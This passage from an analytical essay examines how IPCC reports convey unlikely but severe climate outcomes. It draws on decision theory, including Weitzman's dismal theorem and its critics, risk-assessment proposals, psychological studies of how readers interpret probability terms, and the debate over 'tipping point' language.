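Something similar may be happening with the planet's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat the Earth absorbs and what it sends back to space. AR6 estimated it at 0.79 watts per square metre for 2006–2018, and Forster and colleagues put it at 1.12 for 2013–2025. They expected some increase, but the trend is steeper than they can readily explain. They list measurement errors, an underestimated loss of cooling from air pollution, changes in clouds and a higher climate sensitivity as possible causes. Researchers cannot yet tell which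 is responsible. Only a higher climate sensitivity would directly raise the odds of the high-end warming that AR6 called unlikely.

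## Decision theory: when the tail matters more than the middle

Governments setting emissions targets and engineers designing sea walls must decide before anyone can check a 5% estimate against a record of past forecasts. For them, a small chance of a very large loss can matter more than the outcome scientists think most likely. How much more it matters depends on its probability, which IPCC reports often do not give.

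### Literature reviews and risk assessments

Someone reviewing scientific literature wants to know what the evidence supports, so they give most space to findings that many studies back and can reasonably leave out a claim that rests on one disputed model. A risk assessor starts from something people want to protect, such as a city or a food supply, and asks what could destroy it, how likely that is and how bad it would be. The assessor would want to hear about the disputed model, because evidence is also needed to rule out a disaster.

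Bob Ward, of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, used this distinction to criticise the IPCC's 2018 Special Report on 1.5°C. In Scientific American's *New Climate Report Was Too Cautious, Some Scientists Say* (2018), he noted that the Summary for Policymakers did not mention population displacement or conflict. He thought the IPCC might have left these risks out because they were uncertain. Policymakers could conclude that the IPCC had examined the risks and found the impacts unimportant or the probability zero. In the same article, NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt defended the report, calling it even-handed about risks and uncertainties. Both could be right, since a summary can be fair about the risks it covers and still omit others.

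### Expected loss

Economists often compare dangers by their expected loss. They multiply the loss from each outcome by its probability and add up the results. In the invented example below, the losses could be read as billions of dollars. The two cases differ only in how likely the severe outcome is.

| Outcome | Loss | Probability (higher tail) | Contribution | Probability (lower tail) | Contribution |
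|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 66% | 1.32 | 66% | 1.32 |
| Moderate | 5 | 29% | 1.45 | 33% | 1.65 |
| Severe | 60 | 5% | 3.00 | 1% | 0.60 |
| Total | | 100% | 5.77 | 100% | 3.57 |

If the severe outcome has a 5% chance, the expected loss is 5.77, and about half of it comes from that outcome. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 3.57, and about a sixth comes from the severe outcome. The mild outcome is the most likely in both cases and contributes 1.32 in both, so even describing it perfectly would not help anyone tell the two cases apart.

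Suppose that a scheme costing 4 would prevent all the losses. If the mild outcome keeps its 66% and the severe one has probability p, the expected loss is 3.02 + 55p, so the scheme pays for itself when p is above about 1.8%. The IPCC's term "extremely unlikely" covers 0 to 5%, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the scheme is worth buying. "Very unlikely" covers 0 to 10%, which means an expected loss anywhere between 3.02 and 8.52. AR6 gives no probability range for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation.

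AR4 had a similar problem with climate sensitivity. It gave a likely range of 2–4.5°C, which leaves a chance of up to about 17% above 4.5°C if the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends. It did not print that figure, but said that substantially higher values "cannot be excluded". Martin Manning, who helped to run Working Group I's assessment, later explained that some authors thought such values very unlikely, while others thought the upper end too hard to determine. The IPCC could have printed both opinions with the reasons for them. In the invented example, raising the chance of the severe outcome from 5% to 17% more than doubles the expected loss, to 12.37.

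The losses can be as hard to agree on as the probabilities. Lempert and colleagues describe how IPCC economists tried to compare the costs and benefits of climate action in monetary terms for the second report, in 1995. They could not agree on how much weight to give future damage or on the value of a life in rich and poor countries. Governments and authors concluded that a global cost-benefit analysis could not yet be done objectively.

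Expected loss also treats a small chance of ruin as no worse than a certain loss with the same average. Yet homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back, because losing the house would be so much worse than losing the premium. An insurer can rely on averages because it has thousands of customers, but climate losses can't be averaged over many planets.

### The dismal theorem

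Economists represent this dislike of ruin with a utility function, a formula that turns consumption into well-being. A common one is U(c) = c^(1−α)/(1−α), where c is consumption and α measures aversion to risk. The same loss hurts people more the poorer they already are. If α is above 1, utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, combined this idea with fat tails, which he defined as tails where the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than exponentially. A bell curve has thin tails. Weitzman reasoned that scientists have to infer the strength of the climate's response from limited data, which contain little information about events far outside experience. They therefore remain unsure of the scale of the response however carefully they update their estimates,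 and in his argument this uncertainty makes the tail fat.

Weitzman then proved that under these conditions the expected value of one extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this "dismal theorem" means that people today should give up almost everything to guard against ruin, however unlikely. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then cannot produce an answer. The proof assumes that nobody can place a limit on the losses in advance, that people remain averse to risk at every level of consumption, and that the uncertain climate response multiplies whatever shock people cause.

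Weitzman did not recommend giving up everything. To get a finite answer, he added a figure for how much consumption people would trade for a lower risk of losing civilisation, much as governments put a value on reducing the risk of an individual death. The result depends heavily on that figure, which the economist has to choose and which is presumably very large.

Weitzman also made a rough estimate of the tail. Based on 22 studies cited in AR4, he put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C at 5%. Sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where 1.2°C is the warming from doubled carbon dioxide without feedbacks and g is the strength of the feedbacks. A sensitivity of 7°C means g is about 0.83. He added 0.067 for the greenhouse gases that warming releases from soils and permafrost, which raises g to about 0.895 and the warming to about 11.5°C. The small addition has a large effect because 1 − g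 is already close to zero. He rounded his results to a 5% chance of passing 10°C and a 1% chance of passing 20°C, and called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude".

Weitzman's warming estimates now look too high. AR6's very likely range implies a chance of up to about 5% that climate sensitivity exceeds 5°C. With that input, Weitzman's calculation gives about 7°C of warming instead of 11.5°C.

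### Where the theorem fails

The Yale economist William Nordhaus accepted that Weitzman had raised an important point about which probability distributions to use. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus's main objection to Weitzman's theorem is that it relies on infinite losses. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. With Weitzman's utility function, people should pay even if the chance of a hit were one in 10^20 or far smaller. Nobody behaves like that or thinks they should. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

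He also showed that a fat tail isn't enough to produce an infinite loss. In his simplified version, the probability density near consumption c shrinks in proportion to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is finite only if k + 2 − α is above zero. With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, each further tenfold fall in consumption makes the loss of utility about 32 times larger but about 316 times less likely, so the worst cases add less and less to the total. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, each tenfold fall makes the loss about 316 times larger but only 100 times less likely, so the total grows without limit.

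Nordhaus then looked for evidence that the real tail is fat enough. He found that records of ancient climates set a secure but fairly high upper limit on the climate's response. Two databases of past economic disasters did not have fat enough tails either. The last check is weak because no database of economic history contains a global economic collapse.

Finally, the theorem does not model any policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would have no bearing on how much to spend on asteroid defence. To justify spending on climate policy, an economist has to show that the policy makes the catastrophe less likely or less severe.

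Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, also objected to the infinite value that Weitzman's formula gives to an extra unit of consumption. If that value is limited, the infinite result disappears even if the tail is fat, and the probability of a catastrophe matters more than the exact rate at which the tail thins out. Pindyck's article appeared in 2011 alongside articles by Nordhaus and Weitzman (2011). In his, Weitzman wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the technicalities.

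The disagreement is narrower than the word "dismal" suggests. Nordhaus uses the example of a building code that sets how far houses must stand from an earthquake fault. Planners might first ignore every earthquake rarer than once in 100 years, then repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer ones included. If the safe distance levels off, the rare earthquakes matter but there is still a best answer. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best answer. Nordhaus found no "loaded gun" showing that climate change is the second kind of problem, but he agreed that rare events are sometimes extremely important.

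The tail can matter to the IPCC's readers even when every possible loss is finite. In the invented example, an outcome with a 5% chance accounts for half the expected loss.

### Starting from what people must avoid

Decision makers usually want to know both what is likely and how bad things could get, according to a 2015 risk assessment by David King and colleagues. Rowan Sutton, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, draws on that finding in *Climate science needs to take risk assessment much more seriously* (2019) to argue that IPCC Working Group I has concentrated too much on what is likely. AR5's summary, for example, called a collapse of the Atlantic circulation this century very unlikely but did not mention what a collapse would do. AR6 has since corrected this.

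Sutton offers several explanations. The Working Groups divide the subject between them, so physical scientists assume risk is Working Group II's responsibility. The IPCC plans the Working Group volumes long before the Synthesis Report, although policymakers' needs should come first. Some scientists also fear accusations of scaremongering. Sutton gives most attention to the influence of weather forecasting, where scientists can check probabilities against thousands of past forecasts. Climate scientists cannot do this for conditions decades ahead, and Sutton thinks they will never have detailed probabilities for those conditions.

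Sutton proposes writing a small set of physically consistent climate scenarios, including severe ones, and working out the impacts of each. AR6 began to use such scenarios, called storylines. The proposal is in tension with his definition of risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, because the scenarios supply only the impact. For today's climate, he does want estimates of likelihood. Scientists can run models thousands of times to estimate whether a dangerous flood or heatwave now has a chance of 1 in 20, 1 in 200 or 1 in 200,000, which matters a great deal to emergency planners.

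Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, have gone further. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report by the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) and the University of Exeter, applies the insurance industry's methods to the whole planet. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. The report contrasts this with carbon budgets that give only a 50% chance of meeting a temperature target.

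Trust and colleagues also recommend reverse stress testing, in which a company imagines that it has gone bankrupt and works out what could have caused it. For the climate, an assessor would start with outcomes such as the loss of a major food-growing region and look for possible causes. If the evidence is thin, the assessor should ask experts for their best judgment and revise it as evidence arrives, because "a best estimate is better than no estimate at all". They also want an independent body to publish a short annual risk report alongside the IPCC's summaries, with no government veto over its contents.

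### Invented precision, false alarms and the IPCC's job

*Planetary Solvency* also illustrates the main danger of this approach: a best estimate can look like knowledge. Its dashboard, also online as Global Tipping Points' *Planetary Solvency Dashboard* (2025), rates "catastrophic" warming of 2°C or more before 2050 as "highly likely", meaning a chance of at least 90%. If human-caused warming continues at the current 0.27°C per decade, it will rise from 1.37°C in 2025 to about 2.05°C in 2050. That makes the chance of passing 2°C look closer to 50% than to 90%, unless warming speeds up, as Trust and colleagues expect.

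The table row that defines "catastrophic" warming also lists more than 2 billion deaths and the loss of at least a quarter of world output. Trust and colleagues explain that the table is not a prediction, and that catastrophic warming doesn't imply an immediate catastrophe for the economy or human life. But someone who sees only the dashboard could easily think the 90% applies to those deaths.

Other numbers need similar care. Trust and colleagues cite an estimate of a 45% chance that "key ocean current circulations" will collapse, possibly as early as 2040, without specifying which currents. They then describe the crop losses that would follow a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, but specialists cannot yet agree on how likely that collapse is. A summary of IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* opens with a possible 50% loss of world output between 2070 and 2090. That figure comes from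 an earlier report whose method was based on reverse stress testing, which starts by assuming failure and so cannot show how probable failure is.

False alarms also waste money and reduce trust, as California's sea-level plans and NASA's 1992 ozone warning showed. In the invented example, someone who buys the scheme because of a 5% estimate, when the true chance is 1%, loses 0.43 on average. Someone who turns it down because of a 1% estimate, when the true chance is 5%, loses 1.77. The loss from underestimating the risk is about four times as large here, but a more expensive scheme could reverse the result. The calculation also leaves out the damage to the scientists' credibility.

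Some critics think policy is already too cautious. Curry (2022), a climatologist who often criticises the IPCC, agrees that climate change is a problem of risk management but complains that the precautionary principle has dominated global policy and served to justify fixed targets for eliminating emissions. She quotes the risk researcher Terje Aven, who thinks current accounts of climate risk lack scientific rigour. Sutton could also agree with Aven, so better risk assessment would not necessarily favour either side.

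The IPCC's mandate to assess published evidence without prescribing policy is another obstacle. A risk assessor has to decide what is worth protecting, and Sutton accepts that any measure of impact depends on people's values. Trust and colleagues sensibly suggest that climate science could follow intelligence agencies, which often have one team gather information and another judge the threat. The IPCC would gather the evidence.

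However, governments could ignore a separate body's risk report because they had no part in approving it. The assessors would also still need the IPCC's chapters to know what is possible.

### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Planners sometimes have to choose a policy before people can agree on the odds. Lempert and colleagues call the usual approach "predict-then-act", in which experts settle on a forecast and planners look for the best policy for it. They warn that this can tempt experts to sound more certain than they are.

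Planners using methods for deep uncertainty start with a proposed policy and test it against many possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. They then adjust it until it does acceptably well across most of those futures, even if it isn't the best choice for any single one. Because people want different things, planners judge the results against several goals, such as cost, safety and fairness. They consider probabilities only at the end, when choosing between the remaining options.

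These methods may still be needed when a probability has been published. Lempert and colleagues imagine scientists who rate an extreme downpour in a river basin as extremely unlikely, with a chance of 0 to 5%. If flood managers would act very differently at 1% than at 5%, they are still deeply uncertain for practical purposes. But engineers with imperfect climate data can use ordinary methods if they run little risk of locking themselves into a mistake.

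Two common methods are robust decision making and adaptive pathways. In robust decision making, a computer tests a plan against many simulated futures and picks out the few factors that best explain when the plan fails. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used this method to find ways to make the Colorado River's water supply less vulnerable. In adaptive pathways, planners map a sequence of measures and decide in advance which signs should make them move from one to the next. The Netherlands uses it for flood protection and water supply, and New Zealand's flood managers have used it for rivers that are flooding more often.

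AR6's Working Group II expressed high confidence that such methods help people make timely decisions and avoid foreseeable harm. Lempert and two of his co-authors helped write that passage, so it is not an independent endorsement. Working Group II also found that few places monitor and evaluate their adaptation measures. The methods have a clear logic, but there is less evidence that using them leaves people better protected.

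For AR7, Lempert and colleagues suggest that Working Group II choose about a dozen typical planning situations and show when each protective measure would begin to fail. They also want the IPCC to outline the Synthesis Report early, with policymakers, and plan the other volumes to support it. Sutton made a similar request in 2019.

### A barrier that can grow

A hypothetical coastal town needs a flood barrier. The sea will probably rise by less than 1 metre over the barrier's lifetime, but 2 metres is possible and nobody agrees on the odds. A low barrier costs 100 and protects against a 1-metre rise, while a high one costs 250 and protects against 2 metres. The town could also spend 120 on a low barrier with stronger foundations and some spare land, then raise the barrier later for another 130. If the sea rises 2 metres and the barrier is too low, flooding costs 1,000.

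| Choice | Total cost if the sea rises less than 1 metre | Total cost if it rises 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Low barrier | 100 | 1,100 |
| High barrier | 250 | 250 |
| Low barrier that the town can raise | 120 | 250 |

The expandable barrier never costs much more than the best choice. If the sea rises less than 1 metre, the town has spent 20 more than it needed to. If the sea rises 2 metres, the town pays no more than if it had built high from the start. On average, the expandable barrier costs less than the ordinary low barrier when the chance of a 2-metre rise is above about 2.3%.

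The plan depends on the town acting in time. If raising the barrier takes 20 years, including the planning, and the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, the town must start when the rise reaches 80 centimetres. If the rate could double, it should start at 60. AR6's estimates of when the sea might reach a given height help with this planning. The town also has to keep the spare land empty, which gets harder as people move in behind the barrier. Lempert and colleagues point out that flood defences attract new settlements, which then need more protection.

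Adaptive plans suit dangers that build slowly enough for people to respond. They help a government much less in deciding how fast to cut emissions, because it may not be able to stop an ice sheet from retreating once the retreat has begun. The government has to act while the probability of collapse is still unknown, but it may not need an exact figure. Like the buyer of the scheme that costs 4, it can work out how high the chance of collapse would have to be for faster cuts to be worth their cost, then ask scientists whether the chance is above that. Scientists who could not defend an estimate of 3% might still agree that the chance is more than 1%.

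## Experiments and surveys on what readers understand

Psychologists have tested how people read the IPCC's probability words and found that readers tend to think a "very unlikely" event is much more probable than the IPCC means. This does not fit the usual complaint that readers end up too relaxed about rare disasters. There is less evidence about how people react when a report mentions a disaster without giving a probability, or omits the disaster entirely.

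### What the public takes "very unlikely" to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. They read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, each containing a probability term. For each sentence, they moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors had in mind and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit.

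A control group of 65 people saw only the sentences. Another 67 could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's definitions. The other 91 saw a range of numbers beside each term, such as less than 10% beside "very unlikely". The table compares the median readings of people who saw numbers in the sentences with those of people who did not.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading, words only | Median reading, words and numbers |
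|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90% or more | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66% or more | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 33% or less | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less | 33% | 17% |

Readers who saw only words gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median probability, 33%, although "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Putting numbers in the sentence lowered the figure for "very unlikely" to 17%, which is still too high. The table of definitions helped much less. Only 7.5% of people who could open it gave a range for "very unlikely" entirely below 10%, compared with 4.6% of the control group. Among readers who saw only words, 64% put some of the terms in the wrong order, as did 50% of those who saw numbers.

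Some of the people who saw numbers were shown narrower ranges than the IPCC's, only five percentage points wide for "very unlikely". The ranges they then gave for the term were typically 12 points wide, compared with 20 for people who saw the full IPCC range. Because readers notice this added precision, a chapter team that was sure the chance of a collapse was below 5% could convey that by printing the figure.

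Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, repeated the test with a nationally representative sample of Americans. Readers again interpreted the terms as closer to the middle of the probability scale than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations also varied with their political ideology and their views on climate change, which the 2009 study had not clearly found. Putting numbers beside the words improved understanding regardless of readers' politics.

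The group's largest study came out in 2014, and Budescu summarised it for an IPCC meeting on communication in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016). The study collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences and were randomly assigned to see them either with the IPCC's table available or with numbers beside each term. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended. Putting numbers in the sentences brought readings closer to the IPCC's definitions, helped people tell the terms apart and made readings more similar across languages. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the average reading was 41% for "very unlikely" and 62% for "very likely".

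Translation adds to the misunderstanding of the IPCC's probability terms. *Lost in translation?*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and varied more from person to person.

Some of the shift towards 50% may come from people who were unsure. Someone who has no idea what the authors meant will probably leave the slider near the middle, which raises the average for rare events even if nobody firmly believes the chance is 40%. The experiments cannot easily separate confusion from belief. But the effect of printing the numbers is hard to dismiss, because the researchers chose at random who saw them.

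### Changing the definitions

The IPCC could also change its definitions to match how people use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used answers from American participants in the international study to find the ranges that best fitted ordinary usage. They then tested these ranges on the British and Australian participants. Although everyone could consult the IPCC's table, only 27% of the British interpretations and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the IPCC's ranges, compared with between 41% and 50% for the new ranges.

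In the new definitions, "very unlikely" means 0–15% and "unlikely" means 15% to 40% or 45%, depending on the method. The Americans gave these meanings for the words alone, which may be why their "very unlikely" is so far below the 33% that the Illinois volunteers gave after reading it in sentences about the climate.

Under the new definitions, readers would misunderstand the probability terms less often, but they would learn less about severe outcomes, since "very unlikely" would cover both a 1% chance and a 14% chance. Budescu's other recommendations to the IPCC avoid this problem. He asked it to print a range every time it uses a probability term, stop the categories from overlapping, and let authors give a narrower range when they have grounds for one. Five years later, AR6's Summary for Policymakers still defined the terms in a footnote.

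### What the misreading means for severe outcomes

In these studies, readers judged rare events to be more probable than the IPCC meant. In the invented example of expected losses, the total is at most 8.52 if the severe outcome is "very unlikely" in the IPCC's sense, but a reader who gave that outcome a 33% chance would calculate about 21. The phrase "very unlikely" itself therefore does not seem to hide the danger of a catastrophe, and may well exaggerate it.

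Only one of the three "very unlikely" sentences in the 2009 study was about a possible disaster, a large abrupt change in the Atlantic overturning circulation. The other two were about heatwaves and heavy rain not becoming more frequent, and about natural variability alone explaining seven centuries of climate change before 1950. Readers who overestimate those two probabilities will doubt the human role in climate change more than the evidence warrants. The same mistake can make people worry too much about a collapse of the circulation and too little about warming in general.

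The severity of an event also affects how people interpret probability words. Budescu and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag, who found that speakers and listeners understand these words differently and that the difference depends on the event's severity. Patt and Schrag suspected that this would lead the public to underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. People may expect forecasters to use stronger words for a hurricane than for a shower, and so assume that a hurricane is less likely than the forecast's wording suggests. The IPCC's scale gives each word the same meaning however severe the event is, so readers who make this adjustment will underestimate the probability.

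For a severe, unlikely outcome, the two effects therefore work in opposite directions. The 2009 study does little to show which is stronger. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the sentence about the Atlantic did not stand out. However, people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about extreme hot and cold nights than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. The researchers attributed this mainly to the vagueness of "extreme", but noted that the severity of the events could also have contributed. To isolate severity, an experiment would have to keep the probability and wording the same and change only the damage.

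Even readers who give a high estimate may not care. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014), a commentary from an international research network, quotes James Painter of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, who thought officials might respond to "low probability" by saying, "Oh we don't need to worry then". He recommended also stating high confidence that the impacts would be major. The scientists at the 2025 Paris workshop had a similar worry about "low likelihood". Both views come from experience, and the Budescu studies can't confirm or refute them, because participants estimated probabilities but made no decisions.

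The studies also leave out much of the language that the IPCC uses for its worst cases. They tested terms from "very unlikely" to "very likely", but not "cannot be ruled out" or sea-level figures that carry "low confidence", which readers could understand quite differently.

### How IPCC authors read their own terms

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 online survey of the experts who were writing AR6 and its Special Reports. The survey was opened by 346 people, though many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 87% called themselves familiar or very familiar with the IPCC's 2010 guidance and 81% said they followed it always or very often, compared with 64% and 53% of social scientists and 64% and 50% of engineers.

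The experts gave the range of probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. They did this for the words alone and for IPCC sentences, including one that called a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century very unlikely. Kause and colleagues then counted how many of the ranges fell within the IPCC's definitions.

| Term | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
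|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

The experts did much better than the Illinois volunteers, few of whom gave a range for "very unlikely" that stayed below 10%. But when "very unlikely" was paired with high confidence, more than half of the experts' ranges did not fit within the 0–10% that defines the term on their own scale. The test is strict, since a range of 5–12% would fail it.

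The effect of confidence ratings on perceived probability matters more for severe outcomes. When the experts saw "medium confidence", they widened their ranges and moved both ends towards 50%. They judged a "very unlikely (medium confidence)" event more probable than a "very unlikely (high confidence)" one. This is a sensible way to treat weak evidence, but the guidance gives no method for doing so. Readers have to decide for themselves how much "medium confidence" adds to the probability of a collapse, and the IPCC gives no figure to check against.

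Kause and colleagues also asked the experts what confidence level they would give to various combinations of evidence and agreement. Under the guidance, authors should report only the evidence and agreement ratings when both are low. Just 12% of the experts declined to give a confidence level in that case. Most of them therefore would not have followed the rule that should apply to a poorly understood ice-sheet collapse. If they did the same in their chapters, some outcomes that should have no confidence level would get one, probably a low one.

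Nearly half of the survey's respondents did not give their discipline, and only 16 physical scientists answered the questions about the guidance, so the comparison between fields is rough. The survey also covered authors, whereas government officials, the main intended readers, may interpret the terms differently.

### Giving readers a worst case

Reports must also choose whether to give a single estimate or add the extremes. Lauren Howe and colleagues tested this in a 2019 study in *Nature Climate Change*. A representative sample of Americans read a scientific prediction of sea-level rise, which in some versions included a worst case and in others both a best and a worst case. Compared with a control message, including both cases increased people's trust in the scientists and their acceptance of the message, but including only the worst case did not.

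The gain also vanished when the message added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. AR4 made a similar admission when it said larger values "cannot be excluded", and AR6's sentence about a rise approaching 2 metres gives a worst case with no matching best case. If the result carries over to IPCC summaries, honest descriptions of deep uncertainty will not earn scientists the extra trust that a neat range does. That isn't a reason to leave them out, since IPCC reports are supposed to inform people, whether or not this increases trust.

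### Telling people about tipping points

Campaigners and some scientists hope that people will take climate change more seriously once they know that parts of the climate system could shift abruptly. Ordinary readers start out knowing little about such shifts. In *Missing the (tipping) point*, Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 851 Norwegian adults in late 2022 and asked them for an example of a climate tipping point. Only 13% could name a correct example or describe a correct feature, and 52% said they knew nothing or very little about the subject.

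In an experiment within the survey, the researchers randomly assigned 424 people to read a text about tipping points, which covered abrupt and irreversible change and the risk of one shift setting off another. The other 427 read a text of similar length about climate change in general. Before and after reading, everyone answered the same three questions about how concerned they were, how serious climate change is and whether people need to act. The tipping-point text raised concern slightly more than the general text, but the effect of each text was very small.

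People often hold settled views about climate change, and two or three minutes of reading may not shift them. Asking the same questions twice in one sitting may also have encouraged people to stick to their first answers. The study did not test how people respond to an outcome described as improbable. One of the two texts mentioned the loss of ice sheets, the Amazon and the Gulf Stream, but it warned that many such changes would become likely without prompt action.

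Nadeau and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found even less effect. In 2020 the researchers recruited 398 people online and randomly divided them into four groups. One group read that temperatures would rise steadily if emissions stayed the same, and watched an animated graph of a straight line. Another read about tipping points and abrupt change, and watched a curve that steepened. A third read only general facts about climate change, and a fourth read nothing. People who read about abrupt change thought it more probable, but they did not see climate change as riskier, more catastrophic or harder to control than people who read about a steady rise. Readers of either forecast were willing to donate more money to environmental organisations than people who had read nothing. With only about 100 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small difference between the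 effects of the two forecasts.

The collapse of the Atlantic circulation reached its largest audience through the 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which changes in the current bring sudden cold. Nadeau and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Thomas Lowe and others in which participants were more concerned about climate change and more willing to act after watching the film. Later studies of the film had inconsistent results. The film is also much longer and more vivid than a paragraph in an IPCC summary, and its events are physically impossible at the speed it shows. In 2022 a group led by Lisette van Beek tested a negotiation game about tipping points with scientists and campaigners involved in climate talks. The game made no significant difference to their survey answers, possibly because they were already very concerned, although the researchers saw signs of greater concern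 in what participants said.

These studies suggest that a short message about tipping points has little effect, good or bad. Advocates of giving such outcomes more space in IPCC reports can't count on it to alarm the public into action, and the experiments don't support fears of mass panic.

### The argument against "tipping point"

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that scientists should use the term much less. They object to putting ice-sheet collapse and the shutdown of the Atlantic circulation under one label, not to the IPCC covering them. Michael Oppenheimer, one of the ten co-authors, criticised the IPCC in 2007 for downplaying the extremes.

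They first complain that the label "tipping point" covers too many different things. Researchers have applied it to ocean currents, electric cars, migration and food waste. It fits badly even within the climate system, because ice sheet loss is self-reinforcing and irreversible but not abrupt on a human timescale. The word "point" also suggests a fixed threshold. One review put the threshold for the Atlantic circulation anywhere between 1.4 and 8.0°C of warming, with low confidence. In some models, the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another under identical emissions, which would mean there is no single threshold temperature.

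They also doubt that tipping points move people to act. Social psychologists have found that people prepare for threats that seem fairly certain and close, but tipping points are uncertain and hard to picture. Governments tend to change policy after a visible crisis such as a flood, and a tipping point may be hard to recognise while it is happening. In a British survey, people had less confidence in society's ability to respond to tipping points than to climate change in general.

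Kopp and colleagues worry about people who mistake 1.5°C, a target governments negotiated, for a physical threshold. Interviews and surveys from 2017 found this confusion even among participants in the climate talks. If the world passes 1.5°C and no obvious catastrophe follows, people may stop believing scientists' warnings. Others may decide it is too late to do anything.

The argument about definitions is the strongest part of the paper, and the scientists who met in Paris later that year partly agreed with it. In the preface to the workshop report, WCRP and IPCC leaders complain that inconsistent terms and "emotive communication narratives" confuse the public and lead some people to disengage. The workshop participants still kept the word.

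The psychological argument is less secure. Kopp and colleagues describe their claims about fear, fatalism and lost credibility as hypotheses that need testing. The 2020 experiment, which they cite, found no sign that the tipping-point message made people feel less able to respond. This result counts equally against the hope that tipping points motivate people and the fear that they paralyse them. The British survey did not vary what people read, so it can't show that the term caused the doubt.

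When Timothy Lenton and colleagues brought tipping elements into the scientific literature in 2008, they warned that smooth projections could lull society into "a false sense of security". The Global Tipping Points Report of 2023, by more than 200 contributors, accepted that the thresholds were uncertain but reached the opposite conclusion to Kopp's group. E&E News' *Climate ‘Tipping Point’ Language Doesn’t Spur Action* (2024) quotes the report as saying that the threat "demands an urgent response" and that the world is "largely flying blind" into it. The report came out before the critique, so it does not address the critique's points about language. But anyone who thinks that gradual curves mislead people needs a way to describe sudden change, and a replacement for "tipping point" would have to describe it at least as well.

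Kopp and colleagues propose the term "unknown-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes for technical use and "potential surprises" for the public. They would describe each outcome in a storyline and say separately whether it is abrupt, irreversible or self-reinforcing. It is an open question whether readers would understand "unknown-likelihood" better than AR6's "low-likelihood". Given how people read "very unlikely", they may well take "unknown" to mean about 50%.

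### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tested whether including an unlikely severe outcome in an IPCC-style summary changes how bad readers think things could get. Howe and colleagues came closest by showing a worst case to only some participants, but their main results were about trust and acceptance. The Norwegian study compared two ways of describing climate change. The belief that the IPCC's omissions make the public complacent is therefore an inference from examples, such as the journalists who took AR4's 59 cm as the new worst case, and from the reasonable assumption that people don't worry about dangers they have never heard of.

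Illinois volunteers who read only words gave "likely" a median probability of 67%, which leaves a third of the probability outside a likely range. Readers who apply that to a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres should expect a fair chance of a higher rise, but readers who ignore the word "likely" would take 1.01 metres as the limit. Finding out how many readers do each requires asking them.

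A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write a one-page summary of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions, and give participants one of four versions at random:

- the likely range alone
- the range, with a separate sentence saying that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out
- the range and that sentence, with "low confidence" added
- the range and a rough probability of passing 1.5 metres, taken from a survey of experts

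After reading, participants would estimate the chance that the sea rises more than 1, 1.5 and 2 metres, and name the highest rise they would prepare for. They would then choose between a low flood barrier, a high one and a low one that a town can raise later, to test whether the information changes decisions as well as opinions. They would also answer questions about trust and concern, to check for side effects. A second survey a month later would test what they remember.

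Suppose 30% of people who see only the range would prepare for more than 1.5 metres. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% in another group, researchers would need about 350 people per version, or 1,400 in all. They should also recruit coastal planners and government officials, because a result from the general public may not hold for people who use the reports in their work.

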